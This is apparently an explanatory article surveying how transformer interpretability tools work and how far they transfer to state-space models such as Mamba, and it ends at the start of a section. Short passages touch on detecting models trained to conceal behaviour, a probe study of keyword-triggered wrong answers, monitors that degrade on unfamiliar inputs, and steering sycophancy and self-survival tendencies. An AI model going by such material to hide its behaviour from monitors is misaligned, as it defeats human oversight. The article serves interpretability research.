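# Would interpretability tools built for transformers work on architectures designed by AI?

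## What do interpretability tools assume about a network?

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network's internal parts produce its behaviour. Researchers try to reverse-engineer the network, roughly as a programmer might work back from a compiled program to readable source code. Many hope to catch dangerous behaviour that testing from the outside would miss. Most of their recent work concerns the transformer, a design that people invented in 2017 and that underlies chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Researchers now also use AI systems to propose new designs, and it is unclear how many of the existing tools would still work on a network that replaced the transformer. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a broad survey of the field, includes among its open questions the wider one of whether the field's concepts, tools and findings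 are specific to transformers or reflect something general about neural networks.

The word "network" covers two things here. One is the architecture, the fixed computation graph that specifies which operations run, in what order, and on arrays of what size. Someone writes it as code before training starts, and the code can be short. Andrej Karpathy's teaching program *minGPT* implements a GPT-style transformer in about 300 lines. Julio's *Demystifying AI* describes a smaller program that Karpathy published in February 2026, a single Python file of about 200 lines that both trains and runs such a model.

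Nobody writes a network's weights, the numbers that training sets inside the architecture. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) points out that developers design the training process but in almost all cases do not understand the mechanisms it produces. One of its examples is a small transformer that learned modular addition (clock arithmetic). A person would add the numbers and wrap around, but the network learned a method that uses Fourier transforms, which researchers worked out only afterwards. Reading the architecture's code would not have helped them, because the same code with random weights cannot add.

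Interpretability tools work on a network's weights or on its activations, the intermediate values the network computes from an input. They depend on the architecture because it determines where those values are and how they combine.

### One transformer layer

A language model splits its input into tokens (words or fragments of words) and looks up a vector for each one. Every layer adds its output to this vector, and the running sum is called the residual stream. A standard layer adds to it twice.

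The attention heads run first. Each head multiplies the vector at every position by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. It compares the query at the current position with the keys there and at all earlier positions, and a softmax function turns the resulting scores into proportions that sum to one, called the attention pattern. The head then averages the values, weighted by these proportions, multiplies the average by a fourth matrix and adds the result to the stream at the current position. This moves information from some earlier tokens to the current one. The heads in a layer run in parallel, and their outputs are summed.

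The MLP layer comes next and processes each position's vector separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix that expands it, typically to four times its length, then applies a simple nonlinear function to each entry. Those entries are the MLP's neurons. A second matrix returns the vector to its original length, and the layer adds the result to the stream.

If $h$ is the stream before the layer, the two steps are

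$$h' = h + \mathrm{Attn}(h), \qquad h_{\text{next}} = h' + \mathrm{MLP}(h').$$

Writing $F(h)$ for everything that the layer contributes, this comes to

$$h_{\text{next}} = h + F(h).$$

After the last layer, an "unembedding" matrix $W_U$ converts the final vector into a score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary, and another softmax turns the scores into probabilities for the next token. (The equations leave out layer normalisation, a rescaling step that researchers can mostly fold into the neighbouring weights.)

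Each transformer layer only adds to the residual stream, so the final vector is the sum of the starting vector and the output of every attention head and MLP layer. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) bases its method on taking this sum apart to see what each piece contributed. The paper notes that a completely linear stream is "very unusual among neural network architectures". Even ResNets, the image networks that come closest among widely used designs, apply nonlinear functions on their stream or whenever a layer accesses it. A new architecture therefore need not have a linear stream.

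### The tools

A linear probe is a small classifier trained to predict a label, such as a word's part of speech or whether the text is Python code, from a network's activations alone. To train one, researchers run the network on labelled text and collect the activations from some layer. If the probe succeeds, those activations contain the information in an easily readable form, though later layers may ignore it. Probes can also succeed by exploiting accidental patterns, so careful researchers train a second probe on random labels and count only the difference between the two accuracies.

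Steering vectors change a model's activations, while probes only read them. A researcher chooses a direction in activation space and adds it to the activations while the model runs. The direction can come from a probe, or from subtracting the average activation on one set of prompts from the average on a contrasting set. Researchers have used a single direction in the residual stream to make language models more or less likely to refuse requests.

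Activation patching measures the causal effect of an internal value by replacing it with the value from another run. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (Rai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) illustrates it with capitals. A researcher runs the model on "The capital city of France is" and on the same sentence about Italy, storing the activations from both runs. The researcher then repeats the French run, but overwrites one component's output with its value from the Italian run. If the answer shifts from Paris towards Rome, that component carried something the answer depended on. The opposite swap, a French value in the Italian run, tests how far the component can restore "Paris" by itself. The substitute has to be a value the network could plausibly encounter, because overwriting with zeros may disrupt the output for reasons unrelated to the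 component's job. Causal abstraction also uses patching, to test formally whether a simple algorithm correctly predicts the effects of such interventions.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, small network that researchers train to rewrite activations as a few active features out of a large dictionary. The motive is that single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, probably because networks store more features than they have dimensions. The SAE's encoder turns an activation $h$ into a longer list of numbers $f(h)$, nearly all of them zero, and its decoder rebuilds an approximation $\hat{h}$ from that list. In the basic version, training minimises

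$$\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert f(h) \rVert_1,$$

where the first term penalises a bad reconstruction, the second penalises too much activity, and $\lambda$ sets the balance. People, or a language model standing in for them, then label each entry by looking at the text that activates it most strongly. By mid-2024 researchers had done this on models with billions of weights, though how many of the resulting features the models really use is in dispute.

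The logit lens takes the unembedding matrix, which normally receives only the last layer's output, and applies it to the residual stream at an earlier layer $\ell$: $\text{logits}_\ell = W_U h_\ell$. The result is a ranking of tokens, in effect the prediction the model would make if it stopped there. This makes sense only if the intermediate vector roughly approximates the final one, and in some models the approximation is poor. Rai and colleagues report that on the language model BLOOM, the lens often just returns the input token in more than half of the earlier layers. To correct for this, the tuned lens learns a matrix and an offset for each layer that translate the intermediate vector into the last layer's format. A 2026 successor, the Jacobian lens, replaces the learned correction with the average derivative of the final stream with respect to the intermediate one.

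To read attention patterns, a researcher plots which earlier tokens a head draws on and guesses the head's function from the plot. These plots are easy to make, but it is also easy to read too much into them. Sawant and Krejčí (2026) note in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* that a pattern shows where information may travel, but not always what the information is or whether the prediction needs it. Individual heads, like individual neurons, can also perform several unrelated functions.

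Circuit analysis looks for circuits, which are sets of connected internal parts that together carry out an identifiable step of computation. The best-known example is the induction circuit, which continues repeated text. Suppose "Mr Dursley" appeared earlier, split into the tokens "Mr", "D", "urs" and "ley", and the text has now reached "Mr D" again. One head has already recorded, at the position of "urs", that the previous token was "D". A second head, at the new "D", attends to the position with that record and raises the probability that "urs" comes next. Researchers find circuits by patching parts and the connections between them. The program ACDC automates the search by cutting every connection whose removal changes the output by less than a set threshold. Some newer work builds circuits out of SAE-like features instead of heads and layers.

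The last approach needs only the weights, not input text. Elhage and colleagues studied transformers with one or two layers and no MLP layers, and multiplied the matrices out. In a one-layer model, each head reduces to two very large tables. The first gives how strongly any token attends to any other. The second, $W_U W_O W_V W_E$, gives how attending to a token changes the score of every possible next token. (Here $W_E$ is the lookup table for the starting vectors, $W_V$ is the matrix that makes the values, and $W_O$ is the head's output matrix.) With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, the second table has about 2.5 billion entries, so they summarised it by its eigenvalues. Positive eigenvalues suggest that the head copies, meaning that tokens raise their own probability, and by this measure 10 of the 12 heads in one model were copying. The tables also exposed mistakes. A head that promotes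 both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must also promote "keep … in bay", because the second table depends only on the token attended to ("keep"), not on the current token ("in" or "at"). Elhage and colleagues left out MLP layers partly because they had had much less success in understanding them.

### What each tool requires

| Requirement | Tools | What would remove it |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Activations that researchers can read and overwrite | Linear probes, steering vectors, activation patching, SAEs | Almost nothing, so long as researchers can run the network themselves |
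| (b) A residual stream to which layers add | Logit lens; less strictly, the tuned and Jacobian lenses | Layers that overwrite or reshape the vector |
| (c) Named parts such as heads and MLP neurons | Attention-pattern reading; circuit analysis with heads and neurons as its units | A design without those parts |
| (d) A known algebraic form of the weights | Analysis of the weights alone | Any operation with a different formula |

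The tools in category (a) are the most likely to keep working after a change of architecture, because every network computes intermediate values, and whoever runs the software can intercept them. Some of these methods are also older than the transformer. Barez and colleagues trace the analysis of hidden activations back to 1991, when Jeffrey Elman studied the internal states of a simple recurrent network, which processes words one after another. By 2015, researchers had found neurons in recurrent networks that tracked quotation marks, brackets and line lengths, and others were beginning to train probes.

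Running is a lower bar than working, though. A researcher still has to choose the right place to read, and in Mamba, the best-known state-space language model, some of what the network remembers sits in a separate state that a transformer does not have. Probes, steering vectors and SAEs also lean on the idea that networks represent properties as directions in activation space. That is a bet about what training produces, and no architecture guarantees it. (Whether single coordinates mean anything is a further question, and there the architecture does make a difference.)

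The logit lens in category (b) is more robust to architectural changes than it looks. It remains usable if a new architecture drops attention but keeps $h_{\text{next}} = h + F(h)$, because the lens doesn't depend on what $F$ is. The tuned lens may tolerate somewhat more change, because its learned corrections can adjust for differences in how layers represent information.

Tools in category (c) need to be adapted to a new architecture. Circuit analysis began on InceptionV1, an image network without attention heads, and researchers had to rethink it in detail for transformers. They kept the idea of a circuit but had to replace the list of parts. Tools in category (d) are the hardest to transfer, because someone has to redo the derivation for every new operation. The existing derivation works for attention because a head happens to become a linear function once its pattern is held fixed, but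 even in transformers it can't get past the MLP layers.

### Method, finding and maturity

When someone reports that interpretability "transfers" to a new architecture, they may mean that the method runs on it, that the old findings hold for it, or that the tooling is ready to use. Any of these can be true without the others.

Activation patching is a method that does not depend on attention heads or a residual stream, so it carries over to nearly any architecture. A finding is what researchers learned by applying a method to particular models, such as that two attention heads cooperate to continue repeated text, or that one direction in a model's activations controls refusal. It could be false of the next architecture even if patching runs there without problems. Rai and colleagues point out that if features and circuits do not recur across models, researchers will need a separate effort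 for each model they have not yet studied.

Maturity means the software and accumulated know-how. Sawant and Krejčí describe TransformerLens, an open-source library that lets researchers store, change or replace activations while running transformers such as the GPT-2 family. Researchers have also learned how to get better results from their tools. When patching, for example, it is usually better to measure the difference between two logits than a single probability, which can miss components that suppress the right answer. The Jacobian lens gives its clearest results in Claude Sonnet 4.5 between about 38% and 92% of the way through the layers. Researchers could not have deduced that range from the definition of the lens, and they would have to find it again for a new architecture.

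Interpretability tools usually explain transformers only partially. In 2026 researchers can extract many features that people find meaningful, trace circuits for particular tasks and shift some behaviours on purpose. In models deliberately trained to conceal a behaviour, they have also detected it from activations alone when standard behavioural tests missed it. But most circuit-discovery methods explain the choice of a single token, not behaviour over a long response, and fine-grained analysis can be impractical on the largest models. Monitors and steering vectors that work on familiar inputs may degrade on unfamiliar ones, and finding a mechanism does not ensure control over it. Barez and colleagues call the assumption that such understanding makes systems safer "largely untested". If a tool does badly on another architecture, its performance should therefore be compared with its patchy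 record on transformers.

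## How well did the tools carry over to state-space models?

State-space models (SSMs) gave researchers their first good chance to test how much the tools depend on the transformer. *Mamba* (Gu and Dao, 2023) presented a language model with neither attention heads nor MLP layers, and reported that a version with about 3 billion weights matched transformers twice its size. Most of the tools predate Mamba, so nobody designed them for it.

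Gu and Dao wanted to process long texts more efficiently. A transformer generating text keeps a growing store of the keys and values of every earlier token. A state-space model (SSM) instead carries the past in a fixed-size state that it updates at each token. Every new token therefore takes the same amount of computation, but the state has to compress whatever the model will need later. Older SSMs applied the same update to every token, and Gu and Dao thought this was why those models were weak on text. Gu and Dao call Mamba a selective SSM because its update depends on the current token, so it can store some tokens and ignore others.

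### Inside a Mamba layer

A Mamba layer takes the residual stream vector $h_t$ at position $t$ and processes it in five steps. (The equations leave out normalisation and some constant offsets, and $\odot$ means multiplying two vectors entry by entry.)

1. **Projection.** Two matrices each expand the vector to twice its length, giving $a_t = W_a h_t$ and $g_t = \mathrm{SiLU}(W_g h_t)$. SiLU is a simple nonlinear function, $\mathrm{SiLU}(z) = z \cdot \mathrm{sigmoid}(z)$. The entries of $a_t$ are the layer's channels.

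2. **Short convolution.** Each channel mixes its current value with its values at the three previous positions, using learned weights $w_0$ to $w_3$:
$$\mathbf{x}_t = \mathrm{SiLU}(w_0 \odot a_t + w_1 \odot a_{t-1} + w_2 \odot a_{t-2} + w_3 \odot a_{t-3}).$$

3. **Selective state update.** Each channel has its own state $s_t$, a list of $N$ numbers. If $x_t$ is the channel's entry in $\mathbf{x}_t$, then
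$$s_t = \bar{A}_t \odot s_{t-1} + \bar{B}_t x_t, \qquad y_t = C_t \cdot s_t + D x_t.$$
Here $\bar{A}_t$ sets how much of the old state survives, $\bar{B}_t$ sets how the new input enters, and $C_t$ sets how the layer reads the state out.

4. **Gate.** The layer multiplies the outputs of all channels, $\mathbf{y}_t$, by $g_t$ from the first step.

5. **Addition.** A last matrix shrinks the result to the stream's length, and the layer adds it to the stream:
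$$h_t^{\text{next}} = h_t + W_o(\mathbf{y}_t \odot g_t).$$

The selection happens in the third step. A learned formula computes a positive step size $\Delta_t$ from the current token. This step size sets $\bar{A}_t = \exp(\Delta_t A)$ and $\bar{B}_t = \Delta_t B_t$, where $A$ is a list of negative numbers fixed by training. A large $\Delta_t$ makes the old state fade and gives the new token a large weight, while a $\Delta_t$ near zero leaves the state almost unchanged. $B_t$ and $C_t$ also depend on the current token, through the matrices $W_B$ and $W_C$.

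| | Transformer layer | Mamba layer |
|---|---|---|
| Additions to the residual stream | Two | One |
| What moves information between positions | Attention heads | The convolution and the state |
| Record of earlier tokens | Keys and values for every token | A fixed-size state |
| Numbers showing which token drew on which | The attention pattern | None that the model computes |
| Processing of each position by itself | A separate MLP layer | The gate and projections, in the same block |

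State-space models keep the additive residual stream that the logit lens needs. But they have no attention patterns to plot and no obvious target for methods aimed at MLP layers. They also have a state, which gives researchers something new to examine.

### Steering, lenses and probes

In *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024) tried three tools that need only readable activations or a residual stream. They applied the tools to Mamba and to RWKV, another language model with a fixed-size state, and compared each with transformers of similar size. The most closely matched pair was Mamba 2.8b and the transformer BTLM-3b, which were trained on the same text collection and which Paulo and colleagues fine-tuned for chat.

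To test steering, the researchers used multiple-choice questions in which one answer displays a behaviour, such as sycophancy, and the other doesn't. They computed a steering vector from the two kinds of answer, added multiples of it to the residual stream and measured how much the probability of the behaviour changed. The largest shift was 0.15 in Mamba, on questions about the model's own survival, and 0.2 in BTLM, on hallucination. Both figures come from whichever layer worked best, so they make the method look more effective than it would at a typical layer. Sycophancy hardly changed in either model. At 7 billion weights, RWKV also responded less than Llama 2 on some behaviours, but more predictably, because adding a larger multiple of the vector to Llama 2 did not always produce a larger effect.

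Paulo and colleagues then computed the same kind of vector from the state, and adding it there also changed the model's behaviour. Steering both the stream and the state usually had a slightly larger effect than steering only one, though less than the sum of the two effects, perhaps because changes to the stream already flow into the state. In one demonstration, they built a state vector from the prompts "Use French" and "Write in English" and added half of it to RWKV's state just before the reply. The model told its story about a dog in French. Adding the vector once was enough because the state carries the change forward, whereas ordinary steering adds the vector at every token.

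The tuned lens behaved much as it does in transformers. It predicted the next token better than the logit lens did at every layer, and its predictions improved steadily with depth. Unlike in transformers, the lenses mostly returned the input token in Mamba's early layers. This happens because Mamba uses the same matrix to look up its starting vectors and to unembed the final ones, not because it is a state-space model. A vector that the model has barely processed therefore decodes back into the token it came from.

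The probe experiment was closer to a safety application. Paulo and colleagues fine-tuned eleven copies of each model to answer questions wrongly when the prompt mentioned "Bob" and correctly when it mentioned "Alice". They trained probes on easy Alice questions and applied them to hard Bob questions, to see whether the activations still contained the right answer. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, a logistic regression probe averaged 0.76 in Mamba and 0.69 in BTLM, the transformer. A detector meant to tell Bob prompts from Alice prompts scored 0.79 in Mamba and 0.84 in BTLM. (The summary table also gives a third probe 0.76 in Mamba and 0.52 in BTLM, but the 0.52 looks like an error, because the transformer's per-task scores in the appendix average 0.71.) In both models the probes were at chance on two of the eleven tasks. The probes therefore work on Mamba about as well,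 and as unevenly, as on a comparable transformer, though differences of this size between one pair of models can't show that either architecture is easier to probe.

### Finding and editing facts

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (Sharma, Atkinson and Bau, 2024) gave the tools a harder test. Earlier researchers had found that in transformers, MLP layers in the early and middle part of the network do much of the factual recall at the last token of the subject (the "Jordan" in "Michael Jordan"), and attention heads in later layers move the result to the end of the prompt. Mamba has neither MLP layers nor attention heads, so it was unclear what the same search would find.

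They ran Mamba-2.8b on prompts such as "Michael Jordan professionally played" and again with Pelé in place of Jordan. Then they patched single values from the Jordan run into the Pelé run, and measured how much of the probability of "basketball" came back:

$$\mathrm{IE} = \frac{p_{\text{patched}} - p_{\text{Pelé}}}{p_{\text{Jordan}} - p_{\text{Pelé}}}.$$

This indirect effect is 0 if the copied value makes no difference and 1 if it fully restores the answer. Averaged over 400 facts, it was high in the same two places as in transformers. The output of the state update mattered only at the later place, so it resembles attention. In Pythia-2.8b, the transformer used for comparison, the MLP layers mattered only at the earlier place, but no part of Mamba did. The gate came closest, but its effect was very weak. Blocking each path separately showed that the state update, the gate and the output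 matrix $W_o$ all contribute to early recall, with $W_o$ contributing most. Patching therefore showed at which token and depth Mamba recalls a fact, but did not tie the recall to one component.

Their second experiment edited facts with a method called ROME (rank-one model editing), which treats a weight matrix as a lookup table from keys to values. If $k_*$ is the vector that represents the subject and $v_*$ is a value that would produce the new answer, ROME makes a small change $M$ to the matrix so that $(W + M)k_* \approx v_*$. After an edit, the model might name England as the country whose president is Emmanuel Macron. In a transformer, researchers apply ROME to the second matrix of an MLP layer. Sharma and colleagues tried it on $W_a$, $W_g$ and $W_o$ in every layer, using 2,000 facts. They scored each edit on whether the model gave the new answer, whether it still did so when the prompt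 was rephrased, and whether similar facts stayed unchanged.

Editing worked in all three matrices over a range of early and middle layers. $W_o$ was the best choice overall, while edits to $W_g$ failed abruptly in some middle layers and edits to $W_a$ in early layers often failed when the prompt was rephrased. These results are useful for editing SSMs, but they are weaker evidence of where Mamba stores its facts, because work on transformers had already shown that the best place to edit a fact need not be the place that patching identifies.

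When a single linear function replaced each model's own step from subject to answer, it recovered more than half of the facts for 10 of 26 kinds of relation in Mamba and 11 of 26 in Pythia.

### Part of a circuit

In *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba*, Ensign and Garriga-Alonso (2024) looked for a circuit in a Mamba with 370 million weights and 48 layers, the smallest that did the task well. Researchers had already studied the same task in GPT-2. In one prompt, three friends called Isaac, Lucas and Lauren go to an office, and then Lauren and Isaac give someone a necklace. The text stops before the recipient's name, and the model has to supply "Lucas".

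Mamba has no attention heads to serve as the circuit's units, so they began with whole layers. Because Mamba has a residual stream, they could patch the connection between two layers with the same arithmetic as in a transformer, subtracting the first layer's output from the second layer's input and adding the first layer's output from a different prompt. They estimated the importance of every connection from gradients, kept the most important ones, and ran ACDC inside the layers to see which parts of the convolution, state update and gate each layer used. The resulting circuit got 88% of new prompts right.

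Layer 39 stood out in another test, in which the researchers blocked all layers from passing prompt-specific information between tokens, then unblocked as few as they could while restoring accuracy to about 90%. Every set that worked included layer 39. Its convolution moves each name's information one position forward, so the researchers collected the inputs to its state update at the token after each name and averaged them separately for each name. Subtracting one name's average and adding another's made the model prefer the new name more than 95% of the time. The usual steering arithmetic thus worked without modification at a site that transformers don't have.

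The explanation is still incomplete. When Ensign and Garriga-Alonso overwrote a second mention of a name with averages taken from the first mention, the averages worked poorly, so some earlier layer must mark names as repeated. They did not find out how it does this, or how the layers after 39 turn the stored answer into a word. All of their prompts came from a handful of templates with single-token names.

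*A Circuit, Not The Circuit* (2026) studies Mamba-2, the successor to Mamba. Mamba-2 gives boundary tokens such as newlines a disproportionately large step size $\Delta$. This "state sink" is easy to detect, but causal tests did not trace it to a unique set of units. A circuit that reproduces a behaviour may therefore be only one of several that can.

### Recovering an attention pattern

Attention knockout was the hardest tool to carry over. In a transformer, a researcher can stop one token from drawing on another by setting the attention score between them to minus infinity before the softmax, which makes the attention weight zero. If the right answer then becomes less likely, the model needed that connection. Mamba doesn't compute a score for each pair of tokens, because its state blends earlier tokens together as it goes.

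Ali, Zimerman and Wolf (2024), in *The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models*, showed how to recover such a number by algebra. Take one channel, start from an empty state and ignore the direct term $D x_t$. The first three states are

$$s_1 = \bar{B}_1 x_1,$$
$$s_2 = \bar{A}_2 \odot \bar{B}_1 x_1 + \bar{B}_2 x_2,$$
$$s_3 = \bar{A}_3 \odot \bar{A}_2 \odot \bar{B}_1 x_1 + \bar{A}_3 \odot \bar{B}_2 x_2 + \bar{B}_3 x_3.$$

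Each token enters the state once and fades a little at every later step. Multiplying by $C_t$ gives the output as a weighted sum of the inputs so far:

$$y_t = \sum_{j \le t} \alpha_{t,j}\, x_j, \qquad \alpha_{t,j} = C_t \cdot \left(\bar{A}_t \odot \cdots \odot \bar{A}_{j+1} \odot \bar{B}_j\right).$$

When $j = t$, there is no fading yet, so only $\bar{B}_t$ remains in the brackets. $\alpha_{t,j}$ measures how strongly token $j$ influences the output at token $t$, so the full grid of these numbers acts as an attention pattern. $C_t$ acts roughly like a query, $\bar{B}_j$ like a key and $x_j$ like a value. The fading has no counterpart in standard attention.

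The trick depends on the state update being linear once $\bar{A}$, $\bar{B}$ and $C$ are held fixed. Elhage and colleagues relied on a similar property when they multiplied out attention heads with the attention pattern held fixed. A recurrent network that applied a nonlinear function to its state at every token would not unroll into a sum like this.

The attention patterns recovered from Mamba are also harder to read than a transformer's. Without a softmax, the numbers in a row can be negative and need not sum to one. Mamba also has a separate pattern for every channel and every entry of the state, which Ali and colleagues estimate gives it about a thousand times as many patterns as a transformer. They averaged over channels to get a single picture per layer, but positive and negative influences can cancel in the average.

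The formula covers only the state update. Sharma and colleagues tried to block a connection by subtracting its term from the output, but Mamba could often still use information from the blocked token, because the convolution had already copied part of each token into the next three positions before the state update. A SiLU follows the convolution, so they could not work out exactly how much to subtract. They instead used a cruder test, replacing a token's $a_t$ with an average value so that no later token could receive anything specific from it. On 700 facts, this test showed that layers 43 to 48 carry important information away from the subject, but it did not identify which later token the information had to reach.

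In *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow*, Endy, Grosbard and colleagues (2025) went back to single connections and set $\alpha_{t,j}$ to zero, usually in nine consecutive layers at a time. The standard Mamba-2 code uses a more efficient method that never constructs the grid of $\alpha$ values, so they first had to rewrite the layer to compute the same function while building the grid explicitly.

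One study compared state-space models (SSMs) of up to 7 billion weights with GPT-2 on 672 facts, and later added Llama 3 and Mistral. In every family, the correct answer became less likely when information from the subject was blocked from reaching the last token in the later middle layers. But GPT-2 also depended heavily on the first token of the prompt, which the SSMs did not. It needed the words that express the relation ("is owned by") in its early layers, while the SSMs needed them in late layers.

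Endy and colleagues found that in Mamba-1 and the 7-billion-parameter Falcon-Mamba, cutting the last token's connection to itself in the final nine layers raised the probability of the correct answer to nearly 1, however low it had been. They did not explain this result, and it is hard to interpret. It may reflect something real about Mamba, or the edit may put the model in a state that never occurs in normal use.

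They argue that their simple method works well enough despite the leak that Sharma and colleagues described, because it reproduces the pattern known from transformers. This argument is reasonable when a cut lowers the probability of the answer. But if a cut changes nothing, the information may still have passed through the convolution, which the method does not cut.

Mamba also allows a kind of knockout that transformers don't. Training fixes the decay rates in $A$, so a researcher can estimate from the weights alone how long each channel retains information. When Endy and colleagues cut the connections from the subject in only the slowest-fading third of the channels, the effect was almost the same as cutting them in every channel. Cutting them in the fastest-fading third had little or no effect.

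Other methods had to be adapted too. Layer-wise relevance propagation works backwards from an output to calculate how much each input contributed to it, using a separate rule for each type of operation. *Bridging Human and Model Attention* (2026) describes how researchers had to modify it for Mamba's SiLU activation, state update and gate.

The state can be hard to interpret even in a simple setting. *On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba* (2026) examines models trained on an artificial task, where they memorise pairs of symbols and return one symbol when shown the other. The raw state showed no clear structure, but the right projection onto the vocabulary revealed the stored pairs. The recovered attention patterns were also close to those of an ideal model that compresses nothing. This supports using $\alpha$, at least on a task where researchers know what the answer should look like.

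### Steering in 2026

By 2026, researchers were using recovered attention patterns as part of larger methods. In *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks*, Mohan, Gupta and colleagues (2026) used them to look for places where Mamba forces too much information through too few components. In a model with 130 million weights, a statistic computed from the weights spiked at layer 20. There, they picked out the subspaces whose activations varied most as the model updated its state, and checked that removing them hurt next-token prediction. Then they amplified the most important subspaces fivefold and others twofold. They report that the same procedure improved seven state-space models by an average of 8.27% across six benchmarks, with settings tuned only on general text.

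That would be a practical success for interpretability on a non-transformer, but the evidence is shaky. Of the 768 subspaces in the layer, 668 passed the first screen and 590 ended up amplified, which is a large share for a bottleneck. The text reports an average gain of 23.32% for Mamba, but the gain it describes as the largest is only 17.5%, on the instruction-following benchmark IFEval. A separate table lists IFEval accuracy at 72.5% both before and after steering. One of the long-context tests also used inputs cut to 256 tokens. Someone should replicate the 8.27% figure before anyone relies on it.

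### From small models to large ones

The largest models in these experiments had about 7 billion weights, and the circuit work used a model with 370 million. Some of the results should hold at any size, because they follow from the equations. A Mamba a hundred times larger would still add each layer's output to a residual stream, and its state update would still unroll. Researchers could therefore run the lenses, patching and knockout on it if they had enough computing power.

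It is much less certain that they would learn as much. Even within this range, size affected the results. Endy and colleagues used a nine-layer window, which covered 37.5% of the layers in their smallest models. The cuts disrupted those models far more than the larger ones, and they recommend smaller windows for smaller models. The tasks were also easy to score because most had a single correct next word or a choice between two answers, and none required reasoning over many steps. The Bob and Alice probes come closest to a test for concealed knowledge, but the researchers had planted the false answers themselves and tied them to one keyword.

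Developers have moved on to hybrid models such as Jamba, which combine Mamba layers with attention. Information in these models can travel through either the Mamba layers or attention, so a researcher who blocks one may see no effect because the other carries the same information. Results from pure Mamba models don't show how often this happens.

Mamba was a fairly easy test for the tools. Gu and Dao replaced attention and the MLP layers, but they kept one vector per token and a residual stream, and their state update is linear enough to unroll. These results give good reason to expect the tools to work, after some rebuilding, on other designs that keep those properties, but very little reason to expect them to work on designs that drop them.

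## Do different architectures learn the same features and circuits?

Even if every tool ran on a new architecture, researchers would still have to find out what the new network had learned. They could skip some of this work if the universality hypothesis is true. It holds that different neural networks trained on similar tasks learn similar features and circuits. Chris Olah and colleagues brought the idea into mechanistic interpretability in 2020, when they showed that the early layers of different image networks resemble one another. If data and task largely determine what a network learns, even an architecture designed by AI would contain many features and circuits already found in transformers, whereas researchers would have to start again with each new architecture if the architecture determines what the network learns.

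In *Towards Universality*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024) expected the features and circuits learned by different architectures to be only partly the same, and tried to measure how much difference changing the architecture makes.

### Matching features between Mamba and a transformer

They chose two small models that differ mainly in architecture. Pythia-160M is a transformer with 12 layers, and Mamba-130M is a state-space model with 24. Both were trained on the same text, use the same tokenizer and have a residual stream 768 numbers wide. Mamba has no real counterpart to MLP neurons, so the researchers compared SAE features rather than neurons. They trained a separate SAE with 24,576 features on the residual stream after each layer of both models.

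They then ran both models on the same million tokens and recorded how strongly each feature responded to each token. If $v^P_i$ is the record for feature $i$ in Pythia and $v^M_j$ is the record for feature $j$ in Mamba, the score for feature $i$ is its correlation with the best match anywhere in Mamba:

$$\rho_i = \max_j \, \mathrm{corr}(v^P_i, v^M_j).$$

A score of 1 means the two features rise and fall together exactly. An average score is hard to interpret by itself, because even two SAEs trained on the same model find somewhat different features. Wang and colleagues therefore ran the same search in two easier cases.

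| Where they looked for matches to Pythia's features | What differs | Mean best correlation |
|---|---|---|
| A second set of SAEs on the same Pythia | SAE training | 0.81 |
| A second Pythia with a different random seed | Also the starting weights and the order of the data | 0.76 |
| Mamba | Also the architecture | 0.74 |

Changing the architecture lowers the similarity score by only 0.02 more than changing the random seed does. For more than 60% of Pythia's features, the two scores were almost equal, and more than 30% had a match in Mamba that scored above 0.95. Matches also tended to be at the same relative depth, so a feature in layer 4 of Pythia's 12 usually matched one around layer 8 of Mamba's 24. The same search using individual neurons instead of SAE features found almost no similarity. Replacing Mamba with RWKV gave slightly lower scores but otherwise similar results.

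The best-matching features are mostly the simplest. Pairs with a correlation near 1 typically respond to a single token, such as a punctuation mark, a digit or a word ending. It isn't surprising that both models have a feature for brackets, since any language model with this tokenizer has to distinguish an opening bracket from a comma. Features for more abstract themes mostly scored between 0.3 and 0.8, partly because two features can respond to the same theme but most strongly to different examples of it. Features that scored below about 0.2 usually made no sense to a human reader.

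Comparing Mamba's score with the second Pythia's corrects for much of this, because simple features raise both scores. But the correction may be incomplete, because Mamba has twice as many layers as the second Pythia. Each feature therefore had twice as many candidates to match, and the best score tends to be higher when there are more candidates. Changing the architecture may lower the score by somewhat more than 0.02.

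### The induction circuit, one position late

Wang and colleagues also looked in Mamba for the induction circuit, which continues repeated text. They used path patching, a form of activation patching in which the replaced value can affect the output only along chosen routes. Each input was a random sequence that contained a token A followed by a token B and ended with A again, so the model should predict B.

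First they replaced one layer's state just before the second A with the state from a run that had a different token in B's place. In layer 17, this lowered B's logit by about 8 to 10, whether the two As were 8 or 128 tokens apart. Layer 20 had a much smaller effect, and most other layers had almost none. Next they looked for where the information had entered layer 17's state. Replacing the state's input at A or at B made no difference. Nearly all of the effect came from the input at the token after B, where the short convolution had mixed A and B. Replacing either one's contribution there lowered B's logit by at least 8.

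In the "Mr Dursley" example, a transformer's first head stores at "urs" the information that the previous token was "D". In Mamba, this link forms one token later, at "ley", where the convolution combines "D" with "urs" and passes the result into the state. When "D" appears again, the model can look up "urs" in the state. Wang and colleagues call this the off-by-one pattern. They also saw it in an early look at a task where the model names who receives a gift. It fits what Ensign and Garriga-Alonso found in a larger Mamba, where the convolution in layer 39 moves each name forward by one position. The architecture doesn't require the delay, since the convolution could combine "D" and "urs" at "urs" instead, and Wang and colleagues don't know why training produces it.

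Mamba therefore uses the same algorithm as the transformer, but in a different location. A researcher who patched the input to Mamba's state at "urs", where a transformer stores its record, would have measured no effect and might have concluded that Mamba has no induction circuit. Wang and colleagues also had no way to measure how similar two circuits are, so they judged the algorithms to be the same by comparing two diagrams. Induction is also one of the simplest known circuits. Any model that continues repeated text must somehow link each token to the one before it, so some resemblance was likely.

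### The claim that 99.98% of features align

*Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers* (Nagaraj, Oruganti and colleagues, September 2026) makes a much stronger claim, that 99.98% of Mamba's features align with a feature in a transformer. It compares the middle layers of Mamba-130M and Pythia-70M, a smaller relative of the Pythia above, on 10 million tokens of Wikipedia.

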